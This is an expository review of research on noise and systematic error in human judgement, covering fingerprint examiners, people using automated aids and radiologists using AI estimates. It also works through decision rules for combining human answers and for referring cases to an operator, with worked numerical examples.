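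People can give stable answers even when their reasoning is imprecise, because they may ignore weak evidence. In another task, 30 people saw a series of marbles and said after each one which of two bags the marbles were coming from, while the bag changed from time to time without warning. They switched answers on about 15% of trials, close to the 14% for an optimal player. A noisy-inference model with the same accuracy would switch on 20%. The best-fitting of five possible explanations was that people left their belief unchanged when they could not see clearly whether a marble was mostly light or mostly dark. They ignored about a third of the marbles for this reason. Measuring only how often they switched would therefore have underestimated the noise in their reasoning.

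### Can a fixed but wrong rule produce varying answers?

In *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) object to routinely attributing variable behaviour to noise in the brain. They propose that poor inference is another major source of this variability. Even a fixed rule could produce different answers when an experimenter shows someone the same case twice, because the person may not receive exactly the same input each time.

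Suppose a doctor estimates the level of a hormone from two blood tests, whose errors have standard deviations of 1 unit and 3 units. The best estimate gives the first test nine times the weight of the second, and its error has a standard deviation of 0.95. If the doctor takes a simple average instead, the standard deviation rises to 1.58, and the variance is almost three times as large. Taking an average involves no randomness, but when the laboratory repeats the tests on the same patient, the doctor's estimate will vary more than the best estimate would, and an observer might well conclude that she is noisy.

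*Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* uses "noise" for variation intrinsic to the person and "variance" for oversensitivity to particular observations. Both can make someone's answers vary across several instances of the same problem.

Telling them apart requires repeating the test results as well as the patient. If the doctor sees the same two numbers again, a simple average gives the same estimate. The repeated cards meet this requirement because participants saw the same tilts in the same order. A wrong rule that depended only on the cards would have given the same answer both times, so it can explain only the systematic third.

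A version of the argument by Beck and colleagues still applies when the case is repeated exactly, if the input varies inside the person. If the doctor has to read the two numbers from blurred dials, she may misread them differently each time, and bad weights will magnify the effect. The card experiments limit this possibility too. People's vision would have had to be about nine times less precise to explain their errors on its own. A wrong rule would therefore have to magnify the variance from their vision about 77 times, compared with less than three times in the blood-test example. To do so, it would have to treat almost identical tilts very differently.

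Even when a participant gives different answers to exactly the same case, she may be following a rule that depends on something unrecorded, such as what she had just been thinking about. This makes little difference to a designer who cannot observe the participant's thoughts, because her answers would be as hard to predict as if they were random.

The two-thirds figure is less certain to apply to other tasks. The optimal rule for the cards is simple addition, so people had little need for a shortcut. A doctor who has to allow for colleagues with shared training, or search a complicated image, cannot do the optimal calculation and must approximate it. Systematic errors could easily make up more than a third of her departures from the optimal rule.

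### Asking the same question in a different form

A researcher who worries that people will remember their first answer might reword the question the second time. Economists have done something similar for decades by asking people to choose between a safer gamble and a riskier one, and to state how much each is worth. People often choose the safer gamble but put a higher value on the riskier one. Many researchers have inferred that people make up their preferences when asked, rather than having stable ones.

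*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that this does not follow if the two kinds of question are subject to different amounts of noise. Suppose 70% of people prefer the safer gamble, and each person's choices reflect their true preference 90% of the time but their valuations only 60%. Then 66% of people will choose the safer gamble but only 54% will value it more highly, although nobody's preference has changed.

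The researchers worked out which pairs of percentages stable preferences could produce and compared them with the results of 323 earlier experiments. Under their strictest assumptions, 45% of the experiments fell outside the permitted range, but only 20% did so by more than chance could explain.

Data on individuals led to a different conclusion. O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 datasets that recorded both the choices and the valuations of the same people. Choices were more cautious than valuations in roughly half of the datasets and less cautious in the rest. The test assumes that preferences and noise both follow normal distributions, so a rejection might mean only that this assumption was wrong. Repeating the question in the same form avoids this problem, because the amount of noise should then be similar both times.

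### Fingerprint examiners

The people who judged cards and marbles were laboratory volunteers, and professionals might be more consistent in work they do every day. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners about seven months after an initial test. Each examiner judged 25 pairs of prints from the first test without being told that they were repeats.

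Each pair had one print of the kind found at crime scenes and one clear print from a known person. The examiner first decided whether the crime-scene print was good enough to use. She then concluded that both prints came from the same finger (an identification) or that they did not (an exclusion), or said that she could not tell. The researchers knew the true answers and had chosen difficult pairs.

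| First decision | Pairs retested | Same decision | Changed to no conclusion | Changed to the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct identification | 265 | 236 (89%) | 20 | 9 |
| Correct exclusion | 470 | 426 (91%) | 44 | 0 |
| Wrong exclusion | 226 | 68 (30%) | 111 | 47 |

Examiners repeated about nine in ten of their correct conclusions. When they changed one, they usually switched to "no conclusion", although they changed nine correct identifications to wrong exclusions. Wrong identifications, which could help convict an innocent person, were very rare, with six in the initial test. The researchers retested four of these, and nobody repeated the mistake. Examiners also made no new wrong identifications on 645 other pairs from different fingers, which suggests a true rate below about 0.5% on pairs like these.

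Examiners changed their decisions mostly on borderline prints. When judging whether a print was good enough to support an identification, they repeated about 90% of their decisions. They would have done the same if they had flipped their decisions at random about 5% of the time on every print, but then a group of 53 examiners would have been unanimous on only 7% of prints. An average of 53 examiners judged each of 252 prints, and they were unanimous on 107 of them (42%). When examiners saw those 107 prints again, decisions changed on only three.

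Examiners were also less consistent on comparisons they had rated as harder. They repeated 92% of the identifications they had rated medium or easier, but only 69% of those they had rated difficult or very difficult. For exclusions, the figures were 88% and 70%. The logit choice model predicts this pattern, which is a reason not to give a professional a single match value for all cases. Ulery and colleagues suggest that print quality varies continuously, and that much of the inconsistency comes from having to sort borderline prints into a few categories.

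In the initial test, examiners sometimes saw the same crime-scene print twice, typically about a week apart. They repeated 92% of their decisions about whether it was good enough to support an identification, compared with 90% after seven months. Memory may have helped them a little over the shorter interval, but changes in their skill or standards over seven months can still explain only a small part of the disagreement.

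The examiners repeated 30% of their wrong exclusions when they saw the same pairs again. They had wrongly excluded 8.8% of matching pairs in the initial test, so they would have repeated about 9% of these errors if errors were equally likely on every pair, and all of them if they had followed a fixed rule. Part of the excess over 9% arose because some pairs misled many people. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would make the same error 19% of the time. The rest reflects something about the individual, since some examiners made many more wrong exclusions than others.

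An agency that wants to catch these mistakes would therefore do better to ask a second examiner than to ask the first one again. The researchers estimate that checking every exclusion would still leave 2.7% of matching pairs with a confirmed wrong exclusion if the same examiner did the checking months later, and 1.7% if another examiner did it without knowing the first result.

### Disagreement with oneself and with others

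Two examiners can disagree even if each is perfectly consistent. They can also disagree when they have exactly the same habits, because each of them varies from one occasion to the next. Suppose examiner i says yes to a particular print with probability q_i and examiner j does so with probability q_j. The probability that they disagree is

average of their rates of disagreement with themselves + (q_i − q_j)²

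The second term is zero if the two have the same tendencies.

Ulery and colleagues measured both kinds of disagreement. On 197 prints that had divided the examiners, an examiner disagreed with herself about 17% of the time and with a colleague about 25%. By this formula, roughly two-thirds of the disagreement between colleagues would remain even if they all had the same habits. For conclusions about prints from different fingers, the figure is about 70%. Lasting differences between examiners matter more for prints from the same finger, where the examiners who often made wrong exclusions were a major source of disagreement.

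*Noise*, the 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, popularised a different test, the "noise audit", in which an organisation gives the same cases to many of its professionals and measures how far their judgements differ. The book counts lasting differences between people as noise, since a customer or defendant has no control over who handles the case. It calls variation within one person's judgements "occasion noise". Only occasion noise corresponds to the noise in a model of an individual.

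An audit in which everyone judges each case once cannot show whether people disagree because they have consistently different views or because each person's judgements vary at random. Suppose half of an agency's examiners always accept a certain print and the other half always reject it. Two examiners picked at random will disagree about half the time, as they would if every examiner tossed a coin. The agency could find out which is happening by slipping some of the same prints back into everyone's work a few months later.

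## Experiments with automated advice

An agency can also get a second opinion from a program. Usually, a person examines the case, sees the program's recommendation and makes the final decision. She again combines two sources, but one is her own judgement, and the experimenter cannot see the evidence behind it. Researchers therefore measure how well she does alone, then work out how well she could do with the advice.

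### Sensitivity and the value of a second judge

The usual measure of performance is sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory. In this theory, each case gives the person some amount of evidence. The evidence varies around one average when the true answer is yes and around a lower average when it is no, and she says yes if it passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

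d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ. A doctor with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of 2. If she lowers her threshold because she is afraid of missing a tumour, the rates might rise to 93% and 31%, but her d′ will still be 2. The measure therefore separates how well she can tell tumours from healthy scans from how readily she says "tumour".

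Suppose this doctor gets advice from an aid with a d′ of 3. The two err independently, and the aid reports how strong its evidence is. If x is a judge's evidence, measured from the midpoint between the two averages, its log-likelihood ratio is d′x. When the doctor adds her own log-likelihood ratio to the aid's, the averages of the total for yes and no lie d₁² + d₂² apart, and its standard deviation is √(d₁² + d₂²). The combined sensitivity is therefore

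√(d₁² + d₂²) = √(2² + 3²) = 3.61

When the two possibilities are equally likely and the threshold is neutral, a judge is right with probability Φ(d′/2). The doctor alone is right 84% of the time, the aid alone 93%, and the best combination of the two 96%.

Many aids give only a yes or no answer. The doctor does best by requiring less evidence for a yes when the aid's answer is yes, and more when it is no. Robinson and Sorkin described this strategy in 1985. With the best thresholds, the doctor has a sensitivity of 3.26 and is right 95% of the time.

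### People with a 93% accurate aid

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) compared people with seven ways of using an aid. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether images of blue and orange dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. About 52% of the dots had the dominant colour. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that had a d′ of 3. The instructions gave the aid's accuracy as 93%. In two of the experiments, the aid also rated the strength of its evidence, for example "Orange 2.14".

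The table gives the sensitivity each strategy would produce for the doctor in the example. The last column shows the average amount by which each strategy's predicted sensitivity exceeded the participants' across the three experiments.

| Strategy | d′ in the example | Prediction minus people's d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting of both judges' evidence | 3.61 | +1.00 |
| Equal weighting of both judges' evidence | 3.54 | +0.92 |
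| Best thresholds after the aid's yes or no | 3.26 | +0.69 |
| Yes if either judge says yes | 3.09 | +0.46 |
| Follow the better judge | 3.00 | +0.29 |
| Probability matching: if they disagree, follow the aid 93% of the time | 2.91 | +0.11 |
| Coin flip: if they disagree, follow the aid half the time | 2.42 | −0.27 |

People's sensitivity was closest to that of probability matching. The aid raised their accuracy from about 84% to about 90%, but they would have been right 93% of the time if they had always copied it.

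The strength ratings didn't help. Sensitivity rose by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments with ratings and by 0.55 in the one without. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants ignored the ratings to save effort. Even equal weighting, which needs no estimate of whether the participant or the aid is better, would have come close to the optimum.

### Random use, or only a similar score?

Bartlett and McCarley ruled out probability matching, a random strategy for using the advice, by measuring how far the aid's answer changed people's readiness to give the same answer. On average, participants moved their thresholds a little under 0.6 standard deviations in the direction the aid suggested, when the best shift for them was about 1.2. Someone with a d′ of 2 and these average thresholds would agree with the aid on about 90% of images, while a probability matcher would agree on almost 99%.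 Participants overrode the aid much more often than probability matchers would have, even though their sensitivity was about the same.

Two other explanations fitted the data equally well. In one, people shift their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, which is a systematic deviation. In the other, each person follows the aid at random on a fixed share of disagreements, and that share varies from person to person. Their fit scores were 2,375 and 2,374, and a difference of three or more counts as considerable evidence.

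The two accounts differ on when people override the aid. Someone who shifts her threshold overrides the aid when her own evidence is strong, whereas someone who defers at random is just as likely to override it when she is unsure. Bartlett and McCarley lean towards the threshold account, partly because random deference would require people's rates of deference to be spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which they find implausible. But people also differed enormously in the Syracuse experiment, so the implausibility of that spread is weak evidence against random deference. People in the experiments performed as well as a random strategy would, but this does not establish whether anyone used advice randomly.

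Even people's unaided errors could have more than one source. A program that counted the dots of each colour in a 256 by 256 image would almost never be wrong, so a participant's d′ of about 2 reflects the limits of her vision. Her vision may be noisy, or the same accidental patterns, such as a cluster of blue near the centre, may always mislead her. The experiment had 300 images for 300 trials, including practice, so it did not test whether she would judge the same image differently a second time.

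### Later tests with better and worse aids

Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, varied the task's difficulty to try to separate the two explanations. In two experiments, participants used numerical readings to judge whether a signal was present. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people choose randomly on every trial between shifting their threshold and deferring to the aid. This gives some support to the idea that people use advice randomly, although their choices would also look random if they deferred for a reason that was not recorded, such as a recent mistake.

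*Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment with 127 people that varied the reliability of an automated aid and the difficulty of the task. People fell furthest short of the optimum when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The paper attributes this to their failure to rely more on the aid when it improved or the task became harder.

The formula for the best threshold makes the problem clearer. In the notation of the paper's supplement, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, the best threshold is ln(β\*)/d′, where β\* is the odds against a signal given the aid's answer. If the aid is right with probability r whichever answer it gives, the best shift is therefore

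ln[r / (1 − r)] / d′

An operator should shift her threshold more when the aid is more reliable or when she is less sensitive. Suppose she always shifts it by 0.57, about the average in the dot experiments. If her d′ is 2, her accuracy is less than one percentage point below what the best shift would give with an 85% reliable aid, but 3.6 points below with a 96% reliable one. If the task becomes so hard that her d′ falls to 1, she should almost always follow the 96% aid, and her fixed shift lowers her accuracy by 12 points. A fixed shift can produce this pattern without any random choice of strategy.

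Giving an aid's advice too little weight can look nearly optimal when the aid is poor. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time, and only the two more reliable aids improved people's performance. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis from the same research programme, explains that people came closer to the optimum with less reliable aids because the best way to use an almost worthless aid is to ignore it. A designer who tests people only with a weak aid could therefore overestimate how well they will use a strong one.

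The inefficiency seems to extend beyond tasks with coloured dots. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024), people's performance again came closest to the least efficient strategies tested.

### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 227 radiologists who estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays. The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probability estimates and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. As the standard of comparison, the researchers averaged the probabilities given by five experienced chest specialists and recorded an abnormality if the average was above 50%.

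The AI's estimates matched the specialists' standard more closely than those of 78% of the radiologists, and a statistical combination of human and AI estimates matched it more closely still. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own moved 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the specialists' standard. The AI's estimates helped the radiologists when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but made their estimates worse when it was uncertain.

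To explain this, the researchers compared the radiologists with a Bayesian, someone who combines the evidence correctly by the rules of probability. They described the combination as

log-odds with AI = w_AI × (log-likelihood ratio of the AI's estimate) + w_own × (log-odds without AI)

A Bayesian would give the AI's estimate and their own judgement a weight of 1 each. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own judgement. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, and the AI's estimate is four times as likely if the abnormality is present as if it is absent. She should move to 50%, but with these weights she moves only to 30%.

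If the radiologists had only given the AI's estimate too little weight, the advice would still have helped, because it would have moved them part of the way towards the right answer. But they also treated the estimate as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect.

Suppose an abnormality is present in 20% of patients and the AI gives a probability of 40%. Taken alone, the AI's estimate is evidence for the abnormality. But if the AI is responding to a faint shadow that the radiologist has already noticed and taken into account, its estimate gives her no new information. If the AI usually gives 60% for X-rays that look like this one to her, an estimate of 40% is a reason to lower her own. A radiologist who ignores the overlap between the AI's information and hers will raise her estimate instead.

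The data fit this account well. The researchers selected cases in which allowing for the overlap and ignoring it should move a radiologist's estimate in opposite directions. In these cases, seeing the AI's estimate increased the radiologists' average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same information would have reduced a Bayesian's error by 0.085. Models that allowed for the overlap fitted much worse than the one that ignored it.

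A pure noise model would not account for this error. It could explain why weak extra information sometimes does harm, since each item adds its own error. But random errors fall on both sides of the right answer, and the radiologists' average estimates rose when the AI gave probabilities between 20% and 60%, where the Bayesian's fell. Noise can raise an average slightly when estimates are close to zero, since they have more room to go up than down, but it does not predict the whole pattern. A designer could reduce noise by averaging several radiologists' estimates, but this would not remove the error if they all counted the shadow twice.

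The readings were also noisy. A radiologist may see an X-ray differently on a second reading, so her estimate without the AI is an imperfect record of what she thought when she had its help. The researchers corrected for this using other radiologists' readings of the same patient, which noticeably changed the numbers but not the conclusions.

In one part of the experiment, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patient cases four times, with at least two weeks between readings. They had different information each time, so the repetition did not test how noisy their judgements were.

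The standard of comparison is the judgement of the five specialists, so a radiologist who spots something they missed counts as wrong. The main results held when the researchers used several other standards, including one based on the other participants' judgements, but all of them rely on radiologists' opinions. Most of these conditions have no definitive test that every patient receives.

Agarwal and colleagues also fitted separate weights for each radiologist and found that they varied, which the average weights conceal. They report that the AI improved the performance of 48% of the radiologists, but this is weak evidence about individuals, because about half would appear to improve by luck alone if the AI helped nobody. They also cite a more informative 2026 finding by Martin that radiologists who could better judge their own accuracy gained more from the AI.

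*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) builds a general model from two similar factors, how well a worker recognises the overlap and how much she trusts the AI. Depending on the AI's capability and the amount of overlap, advice can make the worker and AI together perform better than either alone, make the worker's decisions worse, or leave her with nothing useful to add.

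### How people revise a belief

The radiology model has only two weights and may have the wrong form. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) tested it on far more data in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. Their 377 participants each saw up to 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person pictured was over 21. After each estimate, an AI labelled the face "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participant could revise the estimate.

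If advice is four times as likely to be given when it is right as when it is wrong, a Bayesian who starts at 50% moves up 30 points to 80%, while one who starts at 2% moves up less than six points. Participants instead moved furthest when the advice contradicted a belief near 0% or 100%, and less when they had been unsure. When the advice agreed with their belief, they typically didn't move. The radiology model cannot reproduce this pattern with any weights, because it always predicts the smallest movements near the extremes.

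A rule with no randomness fitted the pooled data better. Suppose a participant takes "More likely Over 21" to mean a probability of at least 50%. If her belief is already 70%, she doesn't change it. If it is 10%, she raises it part of the way to 50%, perhaps to 30%. An analyst who expected Bayesian answers would see this fixed rule as noise.

This does not make the rule a mistake, because half the participants were told nothing about the AI's accuracy and so had no single Bayesian answer to match. Someone who suspects that an AI rarely contradicts a confident person without good reason could justify changing their mind a lot.

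Kovach and colleagues also checked each participant for four properties of the average pattern: moving towards the advice, keeping beliefs in the same order, moving further when the advice was more surprising, and not moving when it was unsurprising enough. All four held for 44.3% of people, and another 55.2% failed exactly one test. Almost everyone passed the first three, but only 46.7% passed the last. The level of surprise below which people did not move also varied, and a version of the rule with a separate threshold for each person predicted individuals better than one with a common threshold.

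Participants revised an estimate they had made moments before, so a slip in the first estimate would usually carry over to the second. There could therefore have been considerable noise even though only about 2% of the revisions went against the advice.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong advice

Designers need to know whether people follow an aid too often or in the wrong cases. Researchers commonly define appropriate reliance as accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition mixes the two problems. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when it disagrees with her initial judgement, then compare her with a rational decision maker who sees the same information.

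For example, suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about whether there is a tumour on each of 100 scans. The AI is right on 45 of 50 ordinary scans, but on only 15 of 50 scans of patients with unusual anatomy. Always following the AI gives 60 correct answers. A rational decision maker would follow the AI on the ordinary scans and the doctor on the others, which gives 80.

If the doctor follows the AI on a random half of the scans, she will get about 50 right. She has relied on it as often as the rational decision maker, so all 30 correct answers she loses come from failing to tell good advice from bad, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. Another doctor who follows the AI on all the ordinary scans and 20 of the unusual ones will get about 72 right. No one who follows the AI 70 times could do better, so her eight lost answers are reliance loss. The framework divides both losses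 by 20, the number of additional correct answers the rational decision maker gets than someone who always follows the AI.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations of the AI's answers made people rely on it too much. People did over-rely on it, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have helped little.

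The size of that loss depends on the reference rule. Almost every question was different, and in the main estimate the rational decision maker could learn from the outcomes in the data which adviser was right on each one. Participants did not have that hindsight, so the estimate can make them look worse at discriminating than they were. Guo and colleagues treat the estimate as an upper bound, and they reached the same conclusions with a more cautious version that grouped similar cases.

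In another of the reanalysed experiments, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, giving both a probability and a yes/no answer. No single fixed rule converted the probabilities into the answers. People may have answered partly at random, or each person may have had their own cut-off.

We also cannot tell from discrimination loss whether noise or a bad rule caused it. The doctor who follows the AI on a random half of the scans loses 30 answers. A doctor who followed it only when the patient's surname began with a letter from A to M would lose the same number on average, because of a bad rule applied without noise.

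## System designs that assume a noisy person

A designer can measure how often people make errors and build the system around those errors, even if she doesn't know whether noise or a bad rule causes them. For example, she might give less weight to an unreliable person's answers or send that person fewer cases. Modelling the errors improves the system only if it leads to different decisions than a design that assumes perfect people. Otherwise, it gives a better forecast of how often the system will fail but doesn't reduce the failures.

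### Combining several people's answers

Vempaty and colleagues studied a fusion centre, a program that receives yes/no answers from M people and gives a final answer. Each person has already combined the reports from her own sources, as the Syracuse students did. The fusion centre can apply the Chair-Varshney rule to these answers if it has each person's error rates.

Suppose each person uses a rule with hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, but flips some of its answers. Her match value is the probability that she gives the rule's answer. The centre may not know each person's match value, but it can use the crowd's average, μ, because the flip formula is linear in the match value. When the true answer is yes, a randomly chosen member of the crowd says yes with probability H = μh + (1 − μ)(1 − h). When it is no, she says yes with probability F = μf + (1 − μ)(1 − f).

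If some people use other rules, the centre averages over those too. A communication channel that reverses some answers has the same effect as extra flips, and a machine that applies its rule perfectly is like a person with a match value of 1. The method therefore works for networks that mix people and machines.

When everyone has the same H and F, every yes has the same weight and so does every no, so the centre only needs to count them. Write π for the prior probability of yes. If k of the M people say yes, the Chair-Varshney total is

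L(k) = ln[π / (1 − π)] + k ln[H / F] + (M − k) ln[(1 − H) / (1 − F)]

As long as people are better than chance, each extra yes raises the total. The centre should therefore say yes when at least K people do, where K is the smallest whole number k that satisfies

k > {ln[(1 − π) / π] − M ln[(1 − H) / (1 − F)]} / {ln[H / F] − ln[(1 − H) / (1 − F)]}

A designer who assumes that people follow their rule perfectly would use h and f in place of H and F. If she gets the same K, her system will make the same decisions as one that allows for noise.

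### How much the noise model helps

Vempaty and colleagues give an example with five people, a rule with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and an average match value of 0.625. They plot the percentage improvement for different priors but don't give the error rates, so the figures below are recalculated from their formulas, using a prior probability of 0.8 for yes.

With these values, H is 0.6 and F is 0.4, so each person is right only 60% of the time. The prior adds 1.39 to the total. If two people say yes and three say no, the noes lead by one. A perfect rule-follower's vote has a weight of 2.20, so that one extra no outweighs the prior and the answer is no. The designer who ignores noise therefore sets K at 3.

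A noisy person's vote has a weight of only 0.41. Even if four people say no and one says yes, the three surplus noes have a combined weight of 1.22, which doesn't outweigh the prior. The centre should decide no only if all five people say no, so K is 1.

When K is 3, the centre is wrong whenever at least three of the five people are wrong, which happens 31.7% of the time. When K is 1, the centre misses only 1.0% of the true yeses but raises a false alarm on 92.2% of the true noes. Its overall error rate is then 0.8 × 1.0% + 0.2 × 92.2%, or 19.3%.

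Modelling the noise reduces the error by 39%, but nearly all of that improvement comes from learning to disregard the five people. A program that ignored them and always output yes would be wrong only 20.0% of the time.

People in the Syracuse experiment were also less noisy than this. The fitted average match value for users of the Chair-Varshney rule was 0.86 with 20 sources. At that value, a person is right 79% of the time, her vote has a weight of 1.31, slightly less than the prior's 1.39, and the best K is 2.

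| Average match value | K if people were perfect | Error | K allowing for noise | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 (the paper's example) | 3 | 31.7% | 1 | 19.3% |
| 0.86 (fitted to the students) | 3 | 6.8% | 2 | 6.4% |

Vempaty and colleagues report an average improvement of around 35% in their example with a match value of 0.625. Averaging the reduction in error over all priors gives about 30%, or 38% without the priors near one half, where K does not change, so their figure is roughly right for the values they chose. With a match value of 0.86, the average reduction is only about 6.5%, and there is none for priors between 0.21 and 0.79. The reduction reaches 46% for priors just below 0.9, but the error rate there is already low.

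Their own results are consistent with this. With a prior of 0.7, they found no improvement unless β, a parameter of the distribution of match values, was at least 1.5, but the fitted values of β for the Chair-Varshney rule are all close to 1. They also ran a simulation with all three fitted rules and describe the gain as high, but they give the 35% average only for the example with the noisier people.

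The noise model is still useful when it doesn't change K. A designer who assumed that people follow the rule perfectly would expect her five-person system to be wrong 0.9% of the time. With people like the students, it would be wrong 6.8% of the time, which she might want to know before deciding how many people to employ.

Knowing which people are noisy could help more than knowing the average noise. Suppose three members of a panel match the rule on 91% of cases and the other two guess, the kind of mixture that could explain the Syracuse averages. With an even prior, K is 3 whether or not the designer allows for the average noise, and the panel is wrong 14.9% of the time. If the centre ignores the two who guess, the error rate falls to 7.9%. Vempaty and colleagues' formulas allow a separate weight for each person, but the centre would need a record of each person's answers to set the weights.

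### Sending cases to a busy operator

Many systems have to choose which cases a person will see, whereas the fusion centre receives an answer from everyone. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) studied a program that labels each object in a batch as hostile or non-hostile. It can refer some objects to an operator, who decides afresh without seeing the program's evidence. The more objects it refers, the less time the operator has for each.

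Write b for the program's estimate of the probability that an object is hostile. If correct labels cost nothing, the expected cost of labelling the object itself is the smaller of

(cost of a miss) × b and (cost of a false alarm) × (1 − b)

If the program refers w objects, the operator's hit rate is H(w) and her false-alarm rate is F(w). The expected cost of referring the object is

(cost of a miss) × b × [1 − H(w)] + (cost of a false alarm) × (1 − b) × F(w)

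plus any fixed cost of a referral. Kaza and colleagues define the referral index as the cost of deciding without the operator minus the cost of referring. It measures how much the system expects to save by sending her that object.

The total saving is the sum of the indices of the referred objects. For a given task load w, the program should therefore refer the w objects with the highest indices. But referring another object makes the operator less accurate on all the others, so the program repeats the calculation for every possible load and chooses the load with the largest total saving.

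Suppose the penalty is 12 for a miss and 8 for a false alarm, as in the study's second experiment. Suppose also that the operator has a hit rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 4.6% with up to ten objects, and that these rates are 75% and 20% with 15 objects.

| Program's estimate that the object is hostile | Index at a load of 10 | Index at a load of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.96 | 2.64 |
| 5% | 0.17 | −1.07 |

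The program gains most by referring the object it is unsure about. Referring the second object helps a little when the operator has time but does harm when she is overloaded.

### The radar experiments

Kaza and colleagues tested the policy on a simulated radar screen. Participants clicked on moving dots to see details such as speed, altitude and weapons, and used a decision tree to label each dot. Even a person who followed the tree perfectly would have a hit rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 4.6%.

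The first experiment measured how error rates change with task load. Each of the 28 participants completed 24 two-minute rounds with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. The researchers discarded data from anyone who finished less than 55% of the objects, which left 18 people. Someone working at a steady pace would have fallen below that limit only by taking more than about 21 seconds per object, while people in preliminary tests took between 9 and 15. The measured rates therefore exclude many of the people who had the most trouble with the load.

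When a round ended, the system labelled any unfinished objects at random, as hostile about half the time, and counted these labels as the operator's. Kaza and colleagues found that a simple model gave error rates within 0.1 of the measured ones. The model assumes that the operator takes 12 seconds per object and follows the tree perfectly until she runs out of time, and that the system labels the rest at random.

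With 15 objects, the simulated operator finishes ten and the system guesses the other five. These guesses lower the hit rate from 87% to 75% and raise the false-alarm rate from 4.6% to 20%, although the operator makes no random decisions. Real participants may have made some slips, but much of their apparent randomness came from the system.

The designer could have reduced the errors from random labels by choosing a different default. In the second experiment, the program used a simpler tree with a hit rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 18%. If the system had used that tree's labels for the five unfinished objects, the overall hit and false-alarm rates at a load of 15 would have been about 85% and 9%. The benefit would be smaller in a system that refers only objects that are difficult for the program, but random labels would rarely be the best choice there either. Kaza and colleagues say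 that they chose random labels for convenience and that other methods are possible.

The second experiment compared the index-based referral policy with a blind one. Fifteen new participants each completed 12 rounds under each policy, and 14 provided valid data. Every batch contained 30 objects. The blind policy always referred seven at random. The index-based policy chose objects using the program's evidence and rarely referred more than nine.

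Costs were lower when the program used the index. The paired t-statistic was 25.6, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹², so chance is not a plausible explanation. The average saving was nearly seven times the standard deviation between participants, probably because the program itself labelled about 23 of the 30 objects in each round. A second test, which the researchers call a worst-case comparison, is less persuasive because, as they describe it, it favours their own policy. They added a standard deviation to the blind policy's cost and subtracted one from the cost of their own.

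The experiment shows the value of choosing referrals by the evidence, but not the value of modelling human error, because both policies used the same measured error rates. For example, in a batch of ten objects like the first in the table and 20 like the second, referring seven of the uncertain objects would save 27.7, while referring seven objects at random would save about 10.0 on average, with the operator equally accurate in both cases.

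The study did not include a policy that uses the evidence about each object but assumes that the operator is equally accurate at any load. That comparison is needed to isolate the value of the human model. Such a policy might send her too many objects, and the load model could then be very valuable.

Kaza and colleagues simulated 25 sets of costs and noise levels, with 2,000 batches of 20 objects for each. The full policy cost at least 15% less than blind referral in every set. A static version, which chose objects by the evidence but always referred the same number, did almost as well. Adjusting the workload from batch to batch therefore added little, though the static policy still used workload-dependent error rates to choose its fixed number. Kaza and colleagues suggest that the static policy may suit operators who find a changing workload stressful.

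### Choosing when to take another look

A system can also use a person's error rates to decide when she needs a better view. In *Optimal Human–Machine Teaming for a Sequential Inspection Operation* (2016), a drone flies over a series of objects and an operator decides whether each one is a target. The drone can revisit a limited number of them, and a controller chooses which ones, and from what height and angle, using confusion matrices measured under different viewing conditions. In *Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)*, Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues (2015) say this line of work aims to produce a standard operator model, based on the features of image collection that most affect how well people detect targets.

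The objects in the tests were vans with a letter on the side, Y for a target and V for a non-target. One member of the research team judged nearly 2,400 first views across 16 combinations of image detail, angle, viewing time and time between objects. Her false-alarm rate was about 3% in the best combination and 70% in the worst.

The same answer from this operator can therefore deserve very different weights. If she catches 90% of targets in both of those combinations, her answer of "target" has a weight of 3.47 in the first and only 0.25 in the second. A controller that uses these weights can accept the first answer and go back to check the second.

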